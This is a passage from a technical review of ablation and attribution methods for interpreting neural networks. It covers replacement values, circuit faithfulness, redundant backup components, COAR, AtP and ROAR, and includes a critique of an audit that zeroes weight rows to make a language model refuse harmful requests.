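| Zero | $0$ | how the model does if the component puts out nothing |
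| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')]$ | how it does if the component puts out its average value every time |
| Resample | $A(X')$ for a random other input $X'$ | how it does if the component responds to the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with the relevant detail changed | how much it relies on the component for that detail |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$ | how well it could do with no information about the input from the component |

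The loss $\mathcal{L}$ in the last row compares the altered model's predictions with those of the intact model $M$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can give later layers a value they never normally receive. For example, a component that outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Resampling always supplies a natural value, but that value can conflict with the rest of the model, as when one head carries the name from another sentence. Li and Janson call the damage caused by such values spoofing. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component normally carries about the input, and argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion.

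Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component knew about the input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation has the least. To see why, let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the component fixed at $a$. Zero and mean ablation each pick one value of $a$. Resampling picks $a$ at random, independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. If $\Delta$ is the rise in loss caused by the ablation, then

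$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} \le \Delta_{\text{zero}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{opt}} \le \Delta_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{opt}} \le \Delta_{\text{resample}}$$

The argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value still depends on $x$ and can leak useful information about it.

### How much of the damage is spoofing

Li and Janson tried each method on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, one component at a time, using the indirect-object task.

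| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ as a share of this method's $\Delta$ (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, substituting the best constant does only about a ninth as much damage as zeroing. It also changes the order of the components, which matters more for a sweep. Zeroing agrees least with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods. Counterfactuals are easy to construct here because the experimenter only has to change the names, but it is much less clear what the counterfactual of a Wikipedia page would be.

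The gaps between methods are also large for circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each method, replacing everything outside it. With optimal ablation, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with resampling. Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the circuits found by search and the one earlier researchers had worked out by hand for this task. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one, whereas under the other methods the search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson think the handmade circuit probably contains the important parts, and that spoofing made it look worse than it was.

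The best constant carries no information about the particular sentence, but it can carry information about the task. For instance, it could push the model toward naming a person. When the experimenter fits constants for many components at once, some of the low loss may come from the fitting rather than the circuit. The constants also depend on which other components are missing, so a row sweep with 18 levels of removal, seven rankings and two orders would need 252 separate fits per model.

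### Circuit scores depend on the replacement

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rescored a handmade circuit under different procedures. The circuit had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when the original researchers replaced the components outside it with their average values over sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell when Miller and colleagues resampled from those sentences instead of averaging over them. It fell again when they replaced components at every token position, and rose when they cut connections instead of whole components. With connections cut at specific positions, which is closest to how the original researchers defined the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Using more sentences to compute the average also raised the score.

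The circuit's score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score by averaging percentages in the real data, where the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

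An experiment by Miller and colleagues with a compiled transformer suggests that there is no general answer to which replacement procedure is right. The model's weights are translated from a short program, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The program reports, at each position in a string, what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. The circuit needs this connection under zeroing, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. An earlier benchmark had tested three search algorithms that rely on resampling against the circuit that zeroing requires, and all three seemed to miss part of it. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to score connections and tested all three against the circuit that resampling requires, the algorithms recovered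 it perfectly.

The replacement value therefore partly defines the task. In the indirect-object case, zeroing also tests the machinery that makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that machinery intact and tests how the model picks between the two names. Zero is sensible for pruning, because a deleted row outputs 0. It is harder to justify when the aim is to find which rows carry information.

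### Activations outside the model's experience

After a large removal, spoofing can also give later layers combinations of activations that no ordinary text produces and that they were never trained to handle. The resulting damage may then reflect these unfamiliar activations more than the importance of the removed components. ROAR addresses the same objection for input features by deleting them and then training a new model.

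*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention move internal states away from their natural distribution. An obvious response is to measure how far they have moved. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags an overwritten activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the component's normal distribution is more than two. This measure accounts for how much each activation usually varies and how the activations vary together.

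Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give reasons to doubt that distance is enough. They added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt but can switch on when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. They then overwrote activations to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she", and switched the pathways off to see which successful changes depended on them. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying those changes in every model. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later neurons back into the range seen in ordinary runs and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This method was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and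 only the combination was unusual.

### Four replies from the row audit

Eswar and colleagues acknowledge the objection and argue that the design of their audit neutralises it. Their main argument is the one about the validity gap, that the shock cancels between the LeRF and MoRF arms. It fails for their gaps in perplexity, as the earlier example showed, and even in loss it needs two assumptions. Suppose the lost information adds $m$ to the loss in the MoRF arm and $l$ in the LeRF arm, and the shocks add $s_M$ and $s_L$. If all these effects add up, the difference in loss is

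$$\text{MoRF} - \text{LeRF} = (m - l) + (s_M - s_L)$$

The shocks cancel only if they are equal and the effects are additive. In a badly damaged model, the effects probably aren't additive.

Removing equal numbers of rows doesn't guarantee equal shocks either. Zeroing the massive activations destroyed the model, but when Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, its performance did not drop. Replacing the massive activations with their average values prevented the damage, so nearly all of the difference was shock. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations occupy two coordinates of the residual stream. If an MLP writes them there, zeroing two rows of its down projection would be enough to remove them.

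Under the MeanActivation ranking, the MoRF arm zeroes the rows with the largest outputs and the LeRF arm zeroes those with the smallest, so the two arms disturb later layers by different amounts. Recalculated from the published curves, the gap in loss between the arms with 5% of the rows removed is between 5.1 and 13.5 on all five models. Many of the high-output rows may well be important, but the gap doesn't measure how much of the damage comes from their importance.

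Eswar and colleagues also treat the gap of the random ranking as a floor. But the expected gap between two random samples of rows is zero, however much zeroing them disrupts the model. The random arms are more useful as a comparison for LeRF, because they show how much damage zeroing the same number of ordinary rows would do. Zeroing the rows that the attribution rankings place lowest does far less. The random arms are not a similar baseline for MoRF, because the top-ranked rows may have unusually large outputs.

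Layer-matched controls are a better defence because they also match the number of rows removed from each layer. On general text, they weaken the MoRF results. With 30% of rows removed from Qwen3-8B, removing LRP's top-ranked rows raises perplexity to 37.4 million, while removing random rows from the same layers raises it to 35.3 million. For IG, the figures are 26.8 and 26.4 million. The MoRF damage at 30% on this model is therefore almost no evidence of whether either method picked the right rows within a layer.

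The controls work much better in the second half of the audit, which aimed to make models refuse harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues scored rows by how much more they promote compliance on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, penalized rows that matter to general text, and zeroed the highest-scoring rows. A separate classifier counted the refusals. The results below are for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each control averaged over three random draws.

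| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refusals, LRP's rows | Refusals, random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The shock of zeroing rows is unlikely to explain the increase in refusals, because the unedited model refuses 48.8% of the hate requests and zeroing random rows seems to make it refuse less. However, this control matches only the number of rows removed, not the size of their outputs. The medical and legal results are also weaker than they look, because a model with 10% of its rows zeroed at random may be too damaged to write anything that the classifier would recognise as a refusal.

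The last and strongest of the four replies is that the refusal results rest partly on abilities that the edited model keeps. A model broadly disrupted by the removal shouldn't be able to refuse harmful requests, comply with harmless ones and still write fluent text. With the attribution rankings on hate and crime, the edited model wrongly refuses at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and its perplexity rises by only 2 to 4 points. But it loses 22 to 34 percentage points on grade-school math problems, and its refusals rise from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful. The reply supports the medical and legal edits much less, because at the upper end of the removal they need, perplexity is 40 to 52 and accuracy on the math problems falls to zero. It also doesn't support the MoRF sweep on general text, which measures only how badly the model breaks.

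### Why LeRF success is better evidence than MoRF damage

The same reasoning applies to the LeRF arm of the sweep. If a model still works after losing its lowest-ranked rows, the shift in its activations can't have broken it. The inequality from optimal ablation makes this more exact: zeroing does at least as much damage as substituting the best constants. This holds for a set of rows as well as for one component, and for loss on real text when the constants minimise that loss.

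On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the 5% of rows that IG ranks lowest raises the loss by 0.23. Using the best constants instead of zeros would raise it by at most that much, so the model needs little of the information those rows carry about the input, at least on this text. Zeroing the 5% that IG ranks highest raises the loss by 11.0. The best constants could reduce that rise to almost nothing, as they did for the massive activations, or they might not reduce it at all. Retraining the damaged model would let it adjust to the missing rows, but it might also learn to replace what they did.

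A bad LeRF result is as ambiguous as MoRF damage. If the model collapses after zeroing the rows that Wanda or MeanActivation ranks lowest, this shows that those rows are unsafe to zero, but they may still carry very little information about the input.

A model that still works after a removal could also be reaching its answers by an abnormal route, like those Liu and Chen planted. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The risk was higher when gradient descent chose the intervention. When easily visible pathways were present, 81 to 100% of one gradient-descent method's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. Zeroing rows doesn't search for a route to the right answer, so it is probably less exposed to this problem. Optimal ablation does fit its constants by gradient descent,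 but Liu and Chen didn't test it.

Repeating the MoRF arm with average outputs in place of zeros would make its damage easier to interpret. Special positions such as the first token would need their own averages, because massive activations occur at only a few tokens and an average over all tokens would remove them almost as completely as zeros would. If the damage disappeared, the model had needed only constants from those rows. If it persisted, the rows would be more likely to carry information that the model uses, though the average might still be a bad constant.

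## Redundant components and what the sweep shows about cause

Even with an ideal replacement value, MoRF damage can be hard to interpret because networks often contain several parts that can do the same job. In such networks, the damage from removing a set of parts is a poor guide to what any one of them does.

### Four causal claims

Someone who writes that a set of components $S$ causes a behaviour may mean any of four things:

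| Claim | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | removing $S$ changes the behaviour | ablate $S$ |
| Preservation | the behaviour survives when only $S$ is left | ablate everything except $S$ |
| Necessity | the behaviour cannot occur without $S$ | rule out every other way of producing it |
| Specificity | random sets of the same shape lack the effect | ablate random sets with the same number of components in each layer |

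The MoRF arm tests for a removal effect, while the LeRF arm tests preservation, since removing the bottom 30% leaves only the top 70%. Neither arm shows that the removed components are necessary. If a model breaks when an experimenter zeroes 1,000 rows, it relied on at least one of them, but the other 999 may have contributed nothing. The model might also work without all 1,000 after further training.

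Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows "sufficient" if zeroing it produces the intended effect, which is a removal effect in the table's terms. This usage is unusual, because a sufficient set is normally one that can sustain the behaviour alone. They also say they make no claim of necessity, since many different sets of rows can have the same effect. They are right not to claim it, but in their sweep tables they label high MoRF perplexity as "better necessity identification", which is wrong, or at least much too strong.

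### Correct individual effects can fail the sweep

Suppose a model has four parts, A, B, C and D, and a score of 10. It gets 6 points as long as A or B is intact, 3 points from C and 1 point from D. Removing A, B, C or D alone lowers the score by 0, 0, 3 or 1 points, respectively. These are exact measurements, so no attribution method could estimate the individual effects more accurately.

| Ranking, most important first | MoRF scores | LeRF scores | ABPC |
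|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, B, A (by individual effect) | 10, 7, 6, 6, 0 | 10, 10, 4, 3, 0 | −0.4 |
| A, B, C, D | 10, 10, 4, 1, 0 | 10, 9, 6, 6, 0 | 1.2 |
| B, C, D, A | 10, 10, 7, 6, 0 | 10, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 0.4 |

Ranking components by their correct individual effects does worse than random order, which averages 0. In the LeRF arm, removing A first does not lower performance. Removing B next lowers it by 6 points, although removing B would have been harmless with A still in place.

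The ranking B, C, D, A has the best LeRF curve that any order can achieve, because it removes one of the two interchangeable parts first and keeps the other until last. But its MoRF curve is the worst of the three, and A, B, C, D has the best. No ranking is best on both curves, so the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to prune the model should use B, C, D, A, even though it puts A and B, which do exactly the same thing, at opposite ends of the list.

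A fairer score would average each part's effect over all possible orders of removal. Removing A causes a 6-point drop only in the half of the orders where B is already gone, so A averages 3. B and C also average 3, and D averages 1. Ranking the parts by these scores gives an ABPC of 1.2, the highest possible, however one breaks the ties.

IG can give the same scores. Let $a$ and $b$ scale A and B from 0 to 1, and write their joint contribution as $6(a + b - ab)$. The gradient for $a$ is $6(1 - b)$. In the intact model $b = 1$, so a plain gradient scores A at 0. IG averages the gradient as $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, which gives A a score of 3. In a real network, this advantage depends on whether IG's path passes through states in which both interchangeable parts are weak.

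### Backup in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so could teach a network to develop backup components. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. If an ablation makes that token less likely, such a layer may lower its score by less, which would hide some of the damage.

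*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of self-repair in several model families when single attention heads were removed and the models were tested on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Some of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream, and some from small groups of neurons in late layers. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

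The best-documented case is the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where three "name-mover" heads write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the intact model's logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than for the other name. Removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so adding up single-head scores would account for only about half of the damage.

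They also prove that some backups cannot be detected from the intact model. They construct a backup component and a component that does nothing, which have the same activation and gradient and no effect when removed alone. Any score computed from those quantities is therefore the same for both. In the four-part example, B would look the same as a fifth part that was never used.

Their own method, CoAx, measures each candidate twice, with the primary set $S$ present and with it removed, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows:

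$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. In the example, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 6 and doesn't change the effects of C and D.

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separate the eight backups from GPT-2 small's other heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5. Four scores computed on the intact model had ROC-AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67. Two scores computed only after removing the name movers reached about 0.76, and CoAx reached 0.94. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage, change in output and depth, CoAx's ROC-AUC fell to 0.40. Exposing the backups therefore depends on which heads are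 removed, since a general disturbance of the same size doesn't expose them.

This comparison somewhat favours CoAx. Researchers originally identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking at what changed, so a score that does something similar is more likely to match their list. In a further experiment that doesn't depend on the list, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the heads that CoAx had selected at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. The model's preference for the correct name dropped sharply, so the response of those heads had been compensating for much of the removal's effect.

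CoAx needs someone to name the primary set first, which is impractical for a sweep over a million rows. A sweep could use the same idea by rescoring the remaining components after each removal. In the four-part example, this removes A first, then D, C and B, which gives the best LeRF curve. Rescoring doesn't help the MoRF arm, which would still begin with C and D because A and B each look dispensable while the other is present. It seems practical for the LeRF arm. The row audit took less than 15 minutes to score a model, so rescoring at all 18 levels of removal would take at most four and a half hours. The steps would have to be small, or a single step could still remove both members of a redundant pair.

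### Backups or counterweights

An October 2026 preprint disputes the idea that backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, and that an ablation merely makes the opposition disappear. (Seth and Sankarapu also worked on the row audit.)

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the signal that separates the two answers. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved them gradually from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through the midpoint between the two statements ($\lambda = 0$), to the value they take on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each setting they measured how much a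 later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed roughly a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at the midpoint and +4 when the core is reversed. An experimenter who saw only the first and last values would think that a backup had switched on. But the contribution rises by 3 in each half of the sweep, whereas a true switch's contribution would stay flat for a while and then rise.

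Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted two intermediate settings with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

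This is good evidence that some apparent backups respond gradually, but Ahmad and colleagues go too far in offering it as the only explanation of self-repair. They chose the 81 units for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. Thirteen of the units and three of the ten heads didn't meet their criteria. The line holds only between the two natural values of the core, and zeroing a component can push the core well outside that range.

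The distinction matters for the sweep because a counterweight can sometimes be detected in the intact model. Its signed attribution score would be negative, so a LeRF sweep would remove it early, before the components whose loss it could have offset. Some counterweights would still escape detection. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 3$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes nothing in the intact model, so it looks like one of the dormant backups in Gong and colleagues' proof.

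### Random subsets instead of one order

The four-part example has 14 ways to remove some but not all of the parts, and a sweep in both directions measures six of them. Within each direction, each set after the first contains the previous one, so one unlucky removal affects every later point on the curve.

COAR, a method from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoids this by ablating random subsets. For a given image, it works as follows:

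1. Zero a random 5 or 10% of the model's components and record the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded margin from which components were present. Each component's coefficient is its score.

Shah and colleagues then drew new random subsets of components and checked how well the sum of the scores predicted the result of removing them. On an image network with 22,720 components, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results. The next-best method, which removed each component alone, reached 0.34. COAR also did best on a vision transformer whose 82,944 components were rows of weight matrices, as in the row audit, though this required 200,000 random ablations. Its predictions were only slightly worse for larger subsets.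 On the smallest network, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the components removed, the share used for fitting, and 0.68 with 15% removed.

Two component scores based on IG had low correlations on all three networks, although IG did well in the row audit. The two tests are very different. Predicting the effect of a random 5% of components on one image requires accurate scores throughout the list, because most of those components are ordinary. A LeRF sweep requires only that the components whose loss does the most damage are not ranked near the bottom.

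Removing random subsets doesn't fully solve the problem of backups either. If each part in the four-part example is removed independently with probability $p$, the regression gives A a coefficient of $6p$, because A matters only when B is missing too. At 5% this is 0.3, less than D's coefficient of 1, so the ranking is still C, D, then A and B. A and B overtake D only when $p$ is above one sixth. With three interchangeable parts the coefficient would be $6p^2$, or 0.015 at 5%. These scores are correct for predicting what happens when 5% of a model is missing, but they can be a bad guide to removing 30%.

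COAR's scores also apply only to the replacement value used to fit them. Shah and colleagues mostly used zero, but the method works with other values.

### Comparing estimates with true individual effects

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) check attribution scores against the measured effect of one component at a time. They give a component the value it has on a second prompt, run the rest of the model and record the change in the output. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, since a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues compare its ranking with the true one in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

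Most of AtP's serious errors came from ranking components too low, and they had two main causes. One was attention that had nearly reached its maximum or minimum, where the gradient is almost zero even though a large change would have a large effect. The other was cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If AtP overestimates the second path by a ninth, it estimates a total effect of zero, and the component seems irrelevant. Self-repair probably produces many such cases, because later layers offset the effect of an earlier one.

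The improved version, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights directly. It also blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute results, so a cancellation that depends on one layer can't hide a component in every result.

An experimenter can then measure the top-ranked components one by one to rule out any that don't matter, but this won't find important components that were ranked too low. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues overwrite random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't, and derive an upper limit on its true effect. The comparison assumes that effects roughly add up. When components interact, the estimate has a bias that grows with the share of components in each subset. In the four-part example, the bias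 for A would be $6p$, which reflects the backup role that measuring effects individually leaves out.

A method could therefore score perfectly on this test and still do badly in a sweep. The ranking C, D, B, A gets every individual effect right. AtP\* works well for finding components that matter on their own, and the sweep is a better test of whether a whole group can be removed.

### Making a model refuse

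The refusal edits in the second half of the row audit test for specificity as well as for a removal effect. To choose which rows to zero, Eswar and colleagues used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and ranked the rows in four steps:

1. At the end of each prompt, subtract the model's score for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", from its score for words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately".
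2. Use LRP or IG to find how much each row pushed this difference toward compliance, and average the result separately over the harmful and the harmless prompts.
3. Convert each average to a percentile within the row's layer, and subtract the harmless percentile from the harmful one.
4. Subtract a penalty for rows that matter to general text.

The final score of row $i$ is

$$S_i = \hat{I}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \hat{I}_i^{\,\text{harmless}} - \lambda\, \hat{I}_i^{\,\text{text}}$$

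where each $\hat{I}_i$ is a percentile between 0 and 1. Suppose a row is at 0.9 for harmful prompts, 0.3 for harmless ones and 0.2 for general text. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it scores 0.5. A row at 0.95 for both kinds of prompt scores 0 or less, because it promotes compliance in general.

Zeroing the top-scoring rows of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised refusals of hate and crime requests to between 82 and 95%, depending on the ranking. Refusal rates were 46 to 77 percentage points higher with LRP's ranking than with the layer-matched controls, which is strong evidence that removing the rows had an effect and that the effect was specific to those rows. But Eswar and colleagues ran the layer-matched control only for LRP on this one model, so specificity is less well established for IG and for the other three models they edited.

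The reported rates are also somewhat optimistic. For each ranking, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the share of rows removed, and reported the one that produced the most refusals while staying within limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless requests. They seem to have chosen it on the same prompts they used for the final result. Neighbouring combinations gave rates up to about 10 to 20 points lower, which would still leave most of the advantage over the controls.

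They give more weight to a second benchmark, SorryBench, on which the edited models refused 76 to 98% of hate and crime requests. But models with randomly chosen rows zeroed refused 78% of hate requests and 84% of crime requests, compared with 76% of crime requests for IG. These results may show that the refusals carry over to new prompts, but they are poor evidence that the attribution methods found special rows.

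The hate and crime edits made the model refuse more harmless prompts and lowered its score on grade-school math problems by 22 to 34 points. Some of this drop probably comes from zeroing any rows, since zeroing a random 0.5 to 1% of rows lowered the math score even more, by 43 to 50 points.

### Different rows with the same effect

The LRP and IG edits both produced refusals, but the two methods mostly chose different rows. Of the rows in at least one method's top 1%, only 3 to 6% were in both, compared with about 0.5% for LRP and a random list. Each method's list therefore shared roughly 6 to 11% of its rows with the other's. These figures compare lists of equal size, but the edits sometimes removed different numbers of rows. For hate and crime on Llama-3.1-8B, the LRP edit removed 2% of the rows and the IG edit removed 0.5%.

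Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is in a redundant subspace, where many different sets of rows work. The result rules out either list being the only one that works, but it doesn't show that the rows back each other up as A and B do. Suppose 100 rows each push the model toward compliance by 1, and it refuses once the total push falls below 80. Removing any 21 rows makes it refuse, and there are four separate sets of 21, yet no row compensates for any other. Zeroing both lists together would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the change in the refusal score is about the sum of the two separate changes, the rows' effects add up, but if it is much larger, the rows probably back each other up.

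The overlap may also be low partly because it is counted by row. If LRP picks a hidden unit's gate row and IG picks its up row, the two methods share no rows, but removing either row silences the same unit. Gate and up rows make up about 78% of LRP's top 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, so this could happen often. This is an inference, since Eswar and colleagues report the overlap only by row.

Counting units instead of rows could also lower the overlap. Suppose the two methods each pick four rows, including both rows of one shared unit, and their remaining picks are single rows from different units. They then share two of six rows (33%) but only one of five units (20%). Overlap by chance would also be about twice as high for units as for rows. Anyone with the saved edits could settle the question by using the lists of zeroed rows to count the silenced units.

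## Removing inputs and retraining: ROAR and its successors

Deleting pixels raises the same doubt as zeroing components, since a network may fail on a damaged picture only because its training data contained nothing similar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ruling out this explanation by training a new network on the damaged pictures (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). They called the test RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), and most later methods change one part of it.

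### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution score for every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share $t$ of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the damaged training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
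5. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.
6. Do all this for $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and plot accuracy against $t$.

ROAR is a MoRF sweep that trains a new network at each point, so a steeper fall in accuracy means a better score. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet (1.28 million training pictures), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They also ran the reverse test, Keep And Retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. They made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

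### The case for retraining

The main evidence for retraining comes from removing pixels at random. The original network classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cuts its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reaches 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contains most of what a network needs for the task, and the drop without retraining is weak evidence of which pixels matter. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement colour is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it as uninformative.

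They also built an artificial dataset in which the right ranking is known. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The label $y$ depends only on the signal $z$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain the signal, while all 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until those 12 features (75% of the total) were gone.

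They present this as a success for ROAR, but the formula can be read another way. The noise is about ten times larger than the signal, so the original model uses the signal-free features to estimate the noise and subtract it. Those features generally get nonzero weights in the least-squares solution, and removing them breaks the original model. A model retrained without them still works because the four remaining features mix signal and noise in different proportions, so it can cancel the noise with those alone. Whether the signal-free features are "important" depends on whether that means important to the original model or for predicting the label.

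### Simple methods did no better than random order

This table shows test accuracy, in percent, after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower is better for a ranking.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| IG | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
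| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods do worse than random order on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues say this holds whatever share of the inputs is removed, although in their own results Guided Backpropagation does slightly better than random order at 10%.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do far better. Both add random noise to the image 15 times and compute a map for each noisy copy. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of each pixel's 15 scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, is mostly no better than random order. Squaring helps partly because it moves pixels with strongly negative scores to the top of the list. But squaring a single map makes it only slightly better than random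 order, so the change in signs doesn't explain most of the gain.

Unlike ROAR, Keep And Retrain ranks IG above VarGrad on all three datasets. When only the top 10% of pixels are kept on ImageNet, accuracy is 70.4% for IG, 63.6% for random order and 53.4% for VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues consider keeping pixels an easier task that separates the methods less well, since most of them score similarly.

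### What the score measures

ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the damaged images for a new network to learn from, which can differ from the information the original network used. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, a correct attribution map would rank the tag highest in pictures that have one. Removing the tag would hardly reduce a new network's accuracy, because it could learn to recognise the horse instead, so the correct map would get a poor ROAR score.

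Hooker and colleagues themselves note that retraining changes the model. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the network had no use for those pixels or other pixels contain the same information. They expect such redundancy to cause a sudden drop once the last copy of the information is removed, which is one reason to test several values of $t$.

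This reply is reasonable for a network that has learned to use most of the available cues. It is weaker when the network has learned a shortcut, which is when people most need a correct explanation. Looking for a sudden drop in accuracy can also reveal redundancy, but it still underrates a faithful ranking. If a network uses only one of two equivalent features, a faithful ranking puts that feature first and the unused one much lower, so accuracy after retraining stays high until the unused one is removed too.

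### Masks that give away the label

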